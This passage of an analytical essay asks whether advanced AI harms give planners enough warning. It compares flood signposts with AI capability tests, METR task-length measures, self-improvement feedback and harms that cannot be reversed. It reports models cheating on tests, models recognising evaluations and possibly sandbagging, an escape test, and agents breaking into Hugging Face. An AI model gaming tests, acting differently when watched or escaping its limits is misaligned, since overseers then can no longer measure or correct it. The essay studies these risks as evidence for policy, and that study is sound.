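Dutch water planners face a slower threat, and they have thought carefully about which measurements would reach decision-makers in time. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, describe the system they developed for the Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water. Planners list the plan's main decisions and assumptions, identify developments that could force a decision or undermine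 an assumption, and then choose what to measure. They check whether each candidate signpost is measurable, timely, reliable and convincing, and whether it fits how the responsible institutions make decisions.

These requirements conflict. Flood damage would convince a minister, but it depends on many things besides the climate, and serious floods are too rare to reveal a trend. Measurements closer to the cause usually give a clearer and earlier signal. The planners therefore track global sea level as well as the level on the Dutch coast, and they count alarms at storm surge barriers as well as closures, since alarms are more frequent. For river floods, they can use average summer flow as a stand-in, because lower summer flows come with higher winter peaks in their scenario.

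Researchers used simulated weather to check when some signposts would signal a change. In a scenario with 4 °C of warming by 2100, half of the simulated futures showed a statistically significant trend in summer drought by some point between about 2025 and 2035. For summer river flow, this happened about ten years later.

Haasnoot and colleagues also suggest a way to ease the trade-off between early warnings and false alarms. For large investments, planners would normally want a strong signal, meaning one with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. A weak signal, with a probability of up to 25%, may be enough to start research or preparations, since these shorten the planners' reaction time if the danger is real and waste little if it is not. The Delta Programme did something like this when early signs suggested that the sea could rise faster than its scenarios assumed. It ordered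 more research but did not bring construction forward.

Faster loss of Antarctic ice is the main reason to fear such an acceleration, which would leave planners less time to replace flood defences. A defence built to cope with another half metre of sea-level rise would last fifty years at 10 millimetres a year, but only 25 at 20 millimetres. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that putting a large flood defence in place could take twenty to thirty years, so at the faster rate work on the replacement would have to begin at about the time the first defence opened. Planners would then have to choose the replacement's height with almost no experience of the faster rise. They could build the first defence higher, but they might spend a great deal preparing for a rise that never comes. For measures that take long to build and whose failure would be very costly, Haasnoot and colleagues accept that waiting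 for a signal may be too risky and that governments may have to decide beforehand.

### What carries over to AI

The distinction between fast and slow interventions applies to AI better than the other lessons from lakes, because it does not depend on lake chemistry. A company can quickly shut down a model on its own servers, whereas a government may need years to pass a law and train inspectors. A warning that comes early enough for the shutdown may be too late for the law. Asking whether there will be enough warning of AI harms therefore makes little sense without naming the action that is supposed to follow.

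The statistical warnings from ecology apply poorly to AI. Critical slowing down requires a pressure that changes slowly compared with the system it acts on, but AI capability may grow faster than institutions can adjust. That looks more like the case in which conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, where ecologists expect no slowing. Ecologists can also compare a threatened lake with others that have already tipped, and they have an equation for the lake, even if they don't know all its values. Nobody has comparable cases or an equation for the effects of advanced AI on a society.

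An AI model may act differently when it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring phosphorus in a lake. The lake results are therefore probably closer to a best case for planning by indicators.

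## Whether AI gives warning before it becomes dangerous

Planners have five main kinds of signpost for AI: capability tests, measures of task length, combined indices, measures of how much AI research is already automated, and incident reports. Some of these change only after harm has begun.

### What planners can monitor

A capability test counts how many of a set of problems a model can solve. Some tests, called benchmarks, measure general skills such as mathematics or programming, while others look for a particular danger. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, checks whether models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet. The success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still thought the models would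 probably fail outside the laboratory, partly because they struggled to get hold of a new computer and keep access to it. It also had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted. Testers can begin this work only once a company has built the model and let them use it.

The task-length measure comes from METR. For most of its hundred or more software tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and times them. It then gives a model six attempts at each task, fits a curve relating success to the time people needed, and finds the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. Testing one model takes one to two weeks of work or more, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Publication can take much longer, and METR doesn't promise to cover every model. Its web page lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without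 a figure.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can keep rising after models master any one benchmark. But Epoch can't update it until the underlying test results are available, and an average of many skills reveals little about a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon.

Companies can also measure how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider this kind of automation the leading indicator most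 relevant to rapid gains. That makes sense, because research speeds up before the resulting models appear. But the companies hold the data and judge their own agents' success.

METR has tried to measure something similar from outside. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which human researchers can achieve an improvement more cheaply than AI can. In a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

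Incident reports come last because something has to go wrong first. Someone then has to notice the incident, work out that AI was involved, and report it. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, a planned British law would make operators of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. This would speed up reporting but not detection.

### The case that AI gives warning

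Epoch's index has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five points went with a doubling in the length of tasks they complete with 80% success. The index's rise therefore corresponds to one doubling about every four months. If planners knew which score was dangerous, they could project when models would reach it, much as coastal planners project when the sea will reach a given level.

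Tests for particular dangers have also given warning. If a government had chosen a 20% success rate at self-copying as its trigger, models would have reached it while they were still unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. The harm so far has also come in steps. The AI-assisted attacks and break-ins of 2026 were serious but not catastrophic, and they alerted people to the danger. But because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, nobody knows how often smaller incidents would come before one.

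Progress in some fields is also less steady than Epoch's average. The AI Security Institute first found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. ITPro reports that the doubling time was under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then have improved even faster. If planners need two years to react, shortening the doubling time from eight months to five lowers the highest safe trigger from 1/8 of the threshold to about 1/28.

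Planners can't tell even from a smooth trend where the threshold for danger is. Karnofsky argues in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) that AI used to have stable, well-understood limits and no longer does. As a result, many possible harms can't be observed today but could be close. He warns that if governments wait until they understand a risk rigorously, it may already be too high.

### When models outgrow the tests

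METR's curve depends on tasks that the model fails. Once a model can solve some of the hardest tasks, the results show that it is better than its predecessors, but not by how much. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR's best estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, which covers nearly four doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at the usual rate.

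Near the ceiling, small choices also affect the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained that a correction to the method had lowered recent results by up to 20%. In May, METR added a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

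How much this matters depends on the trigger. In the earlier example, the trigger was two and a half hours, based on a threshold of 160 hours, a two-year reaction time and a four-month doubling time. METR's tasks could measure that well, and a test that models have outgrown still shows that they have passed any trigger below its ceiling. But with such a test, planners can no longer tell how close models are to the threshold or whether growth has accelerated, so they can't correct a trigger that they set too high.

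Evaluators can add harder tasks. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. By the time of the update, more than six months had passed since METR's notice, enough for more than one and a half doublings at that rate.

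The problem will return, because Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. It may also become harder to fix as tasks get longer, since timing a month-long task means having someone spend a month on it.

Slow reporting adds to the delay. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain why they updated the International AI Safety Report, an assessment for governments, before the next annual edition was due. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over a hundred fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year.

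### What counts as success

A model can cheat on a test by passing the automatic check without doing the task. METR's staff look for runs where this happened and decide how to score them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that decision greatly changed the measured task length, which was 11.3 hours under the strictest treatment of cheating, 71 hours under another, and over 270 hours under the most lenient. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress.

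The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Naam compared benchmark estimates with records of real work at two AI companies. AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes with 80% success at Google and, after an adjustment in its favour, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Witkin also objects, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

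METR's November update includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models may be improving at this kind of task. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

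If benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice, triggers based on them will tend to go off early, which costs money but leaves time to react. Planners can't count on this extra time for every danger. An attacker can easily check whether a program has broken into a computer, so benchmarks may measure hacking ability fairly well even if they exaggerate how well AI does office work.

### Models that recognise a test

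Random errors in a signpost average out over many readings. But if a model recognises tests and acts differently in them, the errors are all in the same direction, so repeating the tests doesn't remove them.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

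A model that recognises a test could hold back a skill or behave unusually well, which would lead evaluators to underestimate the danger. Zvi's *AI #196* mentions Siren, a test in which Anthropic tempts AI agents to escape from 26 closed environments. An agent that stays inside may be safe, or it may have realised that it was being watched.

### Models that outsiders see late

AI companies use their strongest models internally before they release them. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the AI Security Institute warned the British prime minister in November 2026 that companies increasingly do this for months and may never release some models. Governments and independent researchers may therefore learn about new capabilities late. If outsiders first test a model six months after the company starts using it, and task length doubles every four months, the company's newest model could by then handle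 tasks almost three times as long as the tested model can.

This delay may be one reason Epoch's index looks so steady. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development) describes METR's eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR saw results for three internal models that were better than any public one, and estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single step up.

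Government testers can shorten the delay if companies give them early access, but they don't always get it. In September 2026, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Some abilities seem to appear all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In arithmetic, for example, models got almost every answer wrong until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted the improvement from the smaller models' results.

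Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right 60% of the time will get the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. That rises to 11% when the model gets each symbol right 80% of the time, and to 60% when it gets each right 95% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, many of the jumps turned into gradual improvement.

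Researchers then tried to predict the jumps. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which brought out the ability at a smaller scale than usual. From this, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without the extra training. This is useful only for a limited step ahead, and only if researchers know which ability to look for.

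Forecasts from long trends can still fail badly. One group of researchers tracked the length of task that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra near 30 minutes in 2026. All-or-nothing scoring on a single test can't easily explain this, because the estimate combines 37 benchmarks. But the benchmarks include few long tasks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the estimate is rough.

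People who work with the best data have been surprised too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher looks back at their software engineering forecasts for all of 2026, which seemed much too conservative within weeks.

The largest recent jump came on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. A planner who checked it once a year could have seen a score near zero one year and above 60% the next. Epoch's index rose at about its usual rate over the same period. An average can rise steadily while one of the skills it covers improves suddenly, and the danger may depend on that skill.

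### Smooth progress and sudden consequences

Schaeffer's argument is about scores, and it gives little reason to expect that harm will also increase gradually. Partial credit makes sense in an exam, but a cyberattack that fails at the last step may do little harm. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore turn an attack that rarely works into a routine threat. If an attack takes twenty steps and AI completes each one 80% of the time, the whole attack works about once in 87 attempts. At 95% per step, it works more than one time in three.

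AI can become dangerous before it becomes reliable if attackers can make repeated attempts. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticises METR's main measure because 50% success is a low bar and doesn't show reliability. He is right if a company is deciding whether to trust AI with its accounts, but an attacker may be able to fail many times and needs to succeed only once. Even with the 1-in-87 attack, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and failures may alert the defenders, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, planners who wait for reliable performance could easily wait too long.

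Evaluators can get earlier warning by recording how many steps of an attack a model completes, because that number rises before the number of finished attacks does. The New Zealand planners did something similar when they counted small floods to get warning of large ones. The method works only for attacks that someone has thought to break into steps.

Encryption may be an example of an abrupt consequence. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026, American security agencies and large technology companies urged a fast move to new encryption methods after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. He says the situation is still unclear. But codes generally fail abruptly. A mathematical method for breaking one may take years to develop, and everyone who relies on the code is exposed as soon as it works.

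### No fire alarm

Even a clear signal may not lead to action. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat with the student and ignored it, only 10% did. People looked at each other's calm faces and decided nothing was wrong.

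People can usually see smoke without a fire alarm, but once the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that there will be no such alarm for advanced AI. He expected that there would be signs, but that each would be open to dispute and anyone who acted on them early would risk embarrassment.

The reaction to OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024 fits his argument. On a test of fixing real software problems, the best score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. François Chollet, a co-creator of the ARC-AGI benchmarks who was somewhat sceptical of scaling up AI, called the model a "genuine breakthrough". Yet TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reports that many news sites ignored the model in the following weeks, while major newspapers ran headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing. People disagree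 just as much when they have better data. In November 2026, Zvi took METR's findings on Anthropic as a sign that "we are running out of time", while Naam argued from OpenAI's and Google's records that forecasts of imminent superintelligence were far off.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that public incidents can give a warning that test scores can't, because they harm people outside the AI industry and everyone hears about them at the same time. In November 2026, an attack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international accord the following week. He said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since he took office in July.

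The AI Security Institute's letter was probably also a cause, since Burnham cited it along with the attack. But there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, which made the letter harder to dismiss. An incident serves as a warning only if people survive it and can still prevent the next one. It also leaves less time to act than an earlier warning would have. Burnham hoped to secure the accord during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, but its leaders don't meet until November, and he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long.

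## How fast AI could advance

Planners can project a trend only while its pace stays steady. AI could speed up its own progress, because it already does part of the research that improves the next models. If that feedback grows strong enough, planners will have less warning than today's trend suggests. Takeoff is researchers' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

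*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) sorts takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time for elections, treaties and new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so people can use only what they have already prepared. Most people now use the terms more loosely, calling a takeoff fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes many years. The looser usage is adequate for planning, because a government that needs two years to react would be too late for a takeoff of either three days or nine months.

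### The feedback loop

When AI does AI research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, and they improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The balance between these effects depends on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. (Software efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power.)

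Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let S be software efficiency and E the total research effort so far. S grows in proportion to E^r, and new effort arrives at a rate proportional to S. Together these give

dS/dt = k·S^(2 − 1/r)

This is the earlier equation for accelerating growth, with e equal to 1 − 1/r. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes four months.

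| Time taken, in months | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 5.4 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Third | 7.2 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Fourth | 9.8 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Fifth | 13.1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| First ten together | 214 | 40 | 25 | 13 |

If r is 0.7, the loop weakens and the tenth doubling takes almost five years. If r is 2, the tenth takes about five days, unless the software reaches a physical limit first. Small differences around 1 also matter. The trigger in the earlier example failed because each doubling took 10% less time than the last, which corresponds to an r of only about 1.18.

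Nobody knows r well. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in a paper for the research organisation Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The range includes values on both sides of 1, so the loop could fade or accelerate. It also has to be based on past research done by people. They guessed that full automation of AI research would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and gave about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

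Computing power may hold the loop back even if r is high, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Davidson examined this objection in a separate 2025 Forethought article, using a standard economic model in which output depends on both thinking and computing power. If the two count equally and the number of chips is fixed, unlimited thinking can multiply the pace of research by at most 2^(1/|ρ|), where ρ is a negative number that is closer to zero the more easily one input can replace the other. Economists' estimates of ρ for ordinary industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed-up between about 1.8 and 100 times. Davidson leaned towards the higher end for AI, partly because better researchers can learn more from small experiments. That is plausible, but nobody has yet observed a large number of AI researchers competing for a fixed number of chips.

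The table also assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people still do some of it, their share of the work doesn't speed up, so the loop is weaker than one would predict from r alone.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to the passages that Zvi quotes, METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

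METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative, was not the cause. It also thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, which means AI's share has grown since then.

The speed-up came mainly from AI assisting human researchers. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Planners who were waiting for AI to replace human researchers would therefore have missed a doubling of speed. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

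Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains than METR found. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with an older model, they had put the figure at about half that. METR gave these answers little weight. People answered quickly, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor, since much of the work may consist of waiting for experiments to finish.

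Other estimates also depend heavily on the assumed link between a person's output and a company's progress. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the result. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of past studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

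METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But the estimate may soon be too low if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it wasn't confident in the final one.

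Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news of rapid progress. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. The finding deserves to be taken seriously, but so far it is one team's judgement about one company.

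### A forecast that lasted three months

Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, revised its predictions in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Treated as a multiplier, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model, which used settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo.

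The new forecast is that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

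Several methods produce similar dates, but they are not fully independent, because all of them rely at least partly on data from Anthropic. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, gives dates between July and the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

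The group got the earliest date, February 2027, by taking its full model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7 figure. Fewer than one in 25 of the futures generated by Kokotajlo's version remained, so the date depends on combinations of assumptions that the group had thought unlikely three months earlier. The date moves later if the group also assumes that the AI-driven speed-up was only 1.2 in May. Lifland and his colleagues say they published quickly and could not reach strong conclusions about why the August model had been wrong.

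The August forecast shows how much such dates depend on a few inputs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) started from a rough estimate that AI made programmers twice as fast. They assumed that the speed gain (the multiple minus 1) doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once AI made coding 20 times as fast. The gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so companies would reach that point in May 2028. With the doubling time of three and a half months that they derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date moves to November 2027.

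A government that sets its triggers by such forecasts can find that it should already have started preparing. Suppose it needs two years to prepare for a superhuman AI researcher. Under Kokotajlo's August forecast, it could have started at the end of 2026. The November forecast, made three months later, moved that starting date forward by at least a year, to 2025.

The forecasters had warned that they were very uncertain, and a cautious planner could have used their ranges instead of their middle estimates. In August, each of the three gave about a 10% chance that AI would replace human programmers by the first half of 2027. A government that planned for that possibility would have been far better prepared in November. But if the forecasters' odds are right, such preparations would be premature about nine times in ten, which is easier to justify when they are cheap.

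Forecasts can also reverse direction. In August, the same group thought AI was advancing only 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its fast-takeoff scenario from 2025. By November, it thought the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of that scenario. Planners might do better to tie a trigger to the measured speed of progress, but so far companies control that measurement. After reading the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. If she is right, outsiders learned of it only afterwards.

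### Evidence for a slower pace

Cunningham and others concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet self-sustaining. METR's finding doesn't contradict this. If a new tool doubles researchers' speed once, progress runs twice as fast but doesn't keep accelerating, and r could still be below 1. Planners would need to see the speed-up itself grow over several periods before they could tell a takeoff from a one-time gain.

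Anthropic's published estimates were also lower than METR's. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model. Its estimate in a later card, for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR also thought that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

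For a slow institution, the difference between a 1.5-fold and a twofold speedup matters less than it seems. If a measure doubles every four months, an institution that needs two years to react has to start by the time the measure reaches 1/64 of the threshold. If the measure grows 1.5 times as fast, the institution has to start by 1/512 of the threshold, and at twice the speed, by about 1/4,000.

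A new technique could also have caused the acceleration, without any feedback loop in AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models explain METR's result less well, though, because the first ones appeared during the earlier period that METR used for comparison.

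Naam also suggests that part of Anthropic's faster progress may have come from catching up with its rivals. As another possible explanation, he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR has ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies can also buy more of other inputs.

Naam's main objection is that the gap between AI's benchmark results and the work it does inside OpenAI and Google is widening. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could do with 80% success grew much more slowly than benchmark trends implied or *AI 2027* predicted. If real-world ability were instead growing as fast as benchmark scores, even Google's factor of 41 would mean a delay of less than two years, since it is about five and a half doublings.

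Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of 80%. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on longer research tasks between March and October, but they still failed more than half the time. Someone who needs reliable results would see little progress, while a research manager who can discard bad attempts would see a lot. Naam's data are also compatible with METR's central finding. People can work much faster by handing many short tasks to AI, even if it rarely finishes a long project alone.

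Naam's evidence counts heavily against the assumption that current AI could run a research programme by itself. It comes from actual work at two companies, and readers can examine much more of it than of METR's evidence. But it shows little about Anthropic's newest internal models. If Naam is right, planners have longer before full automation than the AI Futures Project thinks. They may still have less time than the old trend suggested, because AI assistance alone can speed up research.

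### From capability to harm

A more capable model has little effect until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products and adopting them across the economy. Factory owners, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Laws, liability and the need to earn trust all limit how fast it is adopted.

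If they are right, adaptive planning should work fairly well for harms that grow with adoption. Mass unemployment would require many employers to reorganise their work, and society would become too dependent on AI only after handing over many decisions to it. Both changes could happen faster than the adoption of electricity, since software needs no new factory, but governments would probably see them developing and could correct at least some mistakes.

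Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, asks what would have to happen for a sudden jump in AI's intelligence to cause a catastrophe within minutes or a couple of weeks. Luuk's conditions amount to this:

- A superintelligent AI exists.
- It already has the knowledge it needs, or can acquire it quickly.
- It can quickly turn that knowledge into control over things that matter.
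- Its knowledge and control are together enough to cause a catastrophe.
- Someone misuses these abilities quickly, or the AI does so itself.

Luuk thinks the need for new knowledge would often limit how fast an AI could advance. To invent a new weapon, an AI would have to test its ideas in the physical world, where experiments take time however intelligent the AI is. Intelligence helps mainly by choosing better ideas to test. Suppose a very intelligent AI spots the best idea 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time, and both otherwise choose at random. If one idea in ten works, the first succeeds in 91% of its tests and the second in 19%, so the first advances less than five times as fast. With these rates of spotting the best idea, it can't advance more than nine times as fast, however rare good ideas are.

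In Luuk's simulations, even a superintelligent agent that always chose the best available idea took about 95 times as long in a physical setting as in a digital one, mostly because each test took 100 times as long. In the digital setting, adding ten points where the agent had to wait for approval cut its lead over an ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

The model is simple and leaves out ways to get around the delay. Every test takes each agent the same amount of time, whereas a real AI could run many copies at once, design quicker tests or replace some experiments with calculation. Luuk calls a step "slow" if it takes months to years. A six-month delay would rule out a catastrophe in the first two weeks, but it would end long before a government that needs two years could react.

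### Harms that do not need wide adoption

Some harms need only one capable system and one opportunity. A cyberattack is the clearest case, because the attacker can test ideas at digital speed and doesn't need anyone else to adopt AI. Luuk treats purely digital routes like this as the main exception to the argument from slow experiments. Harm could also come quickly through a dangerous system that already exists, such as the controls of a power grid, if little more than access permissions protects it. An AI that got past those permissions could cause harm without inventing anything more.

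Biological attacks fall somewhere in between. A new disease would take time to develop and test, but if the dangerous knowledge already exists, AI could help a small group use it even when few laboratories have adopted AI.

A rival could also steal an AI capability before any business had bought it. Lifland and his colleagues expect that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A rival that did so could have the capability soon after its inventor.

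AI can also do harm before the public adopts it, while the company that builds it is using it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The feedback loop doesn't depend on public adoption either, because an AI company can use a new model for research as soon as it is ready.

Slow adoption can make these harms worse. When AI finds a flaw in widely used software, an attacker can exploit it at once, but thousands of organisations must each install the fix. Hospitals and water companies have good reasons to change their systems slowly. This caution protects them from bad AI products, but it also leaves them exposed to attack for longer.

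## Which AI harms cannot be undone

How suddenly a harm arrives is separate from whether people can repair it. For planning purposes, a harm is sudden if people have less warning than they need to react. The same software flaw can therefore be a sudden danger to a hospital that reacts slowly but manageable for a company that can fix it in a day. A harm becomes irreversible at the point of no return, after which no available action can prevent or undo it.

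| | People can repair the harm | People cannot repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Employers adopt hiring software that unfairly rejects some applicants. Adaptive planning suits this well. | People depend more and more on AI until they lose their influence over society. Planners need early triggers. |
| Sudden | An AI-assisted attack takes a ministry's services offline. Planners need fast reflexes. | Thieves steal a dangerous AI model and publish it. Planners have to act before any signal. |

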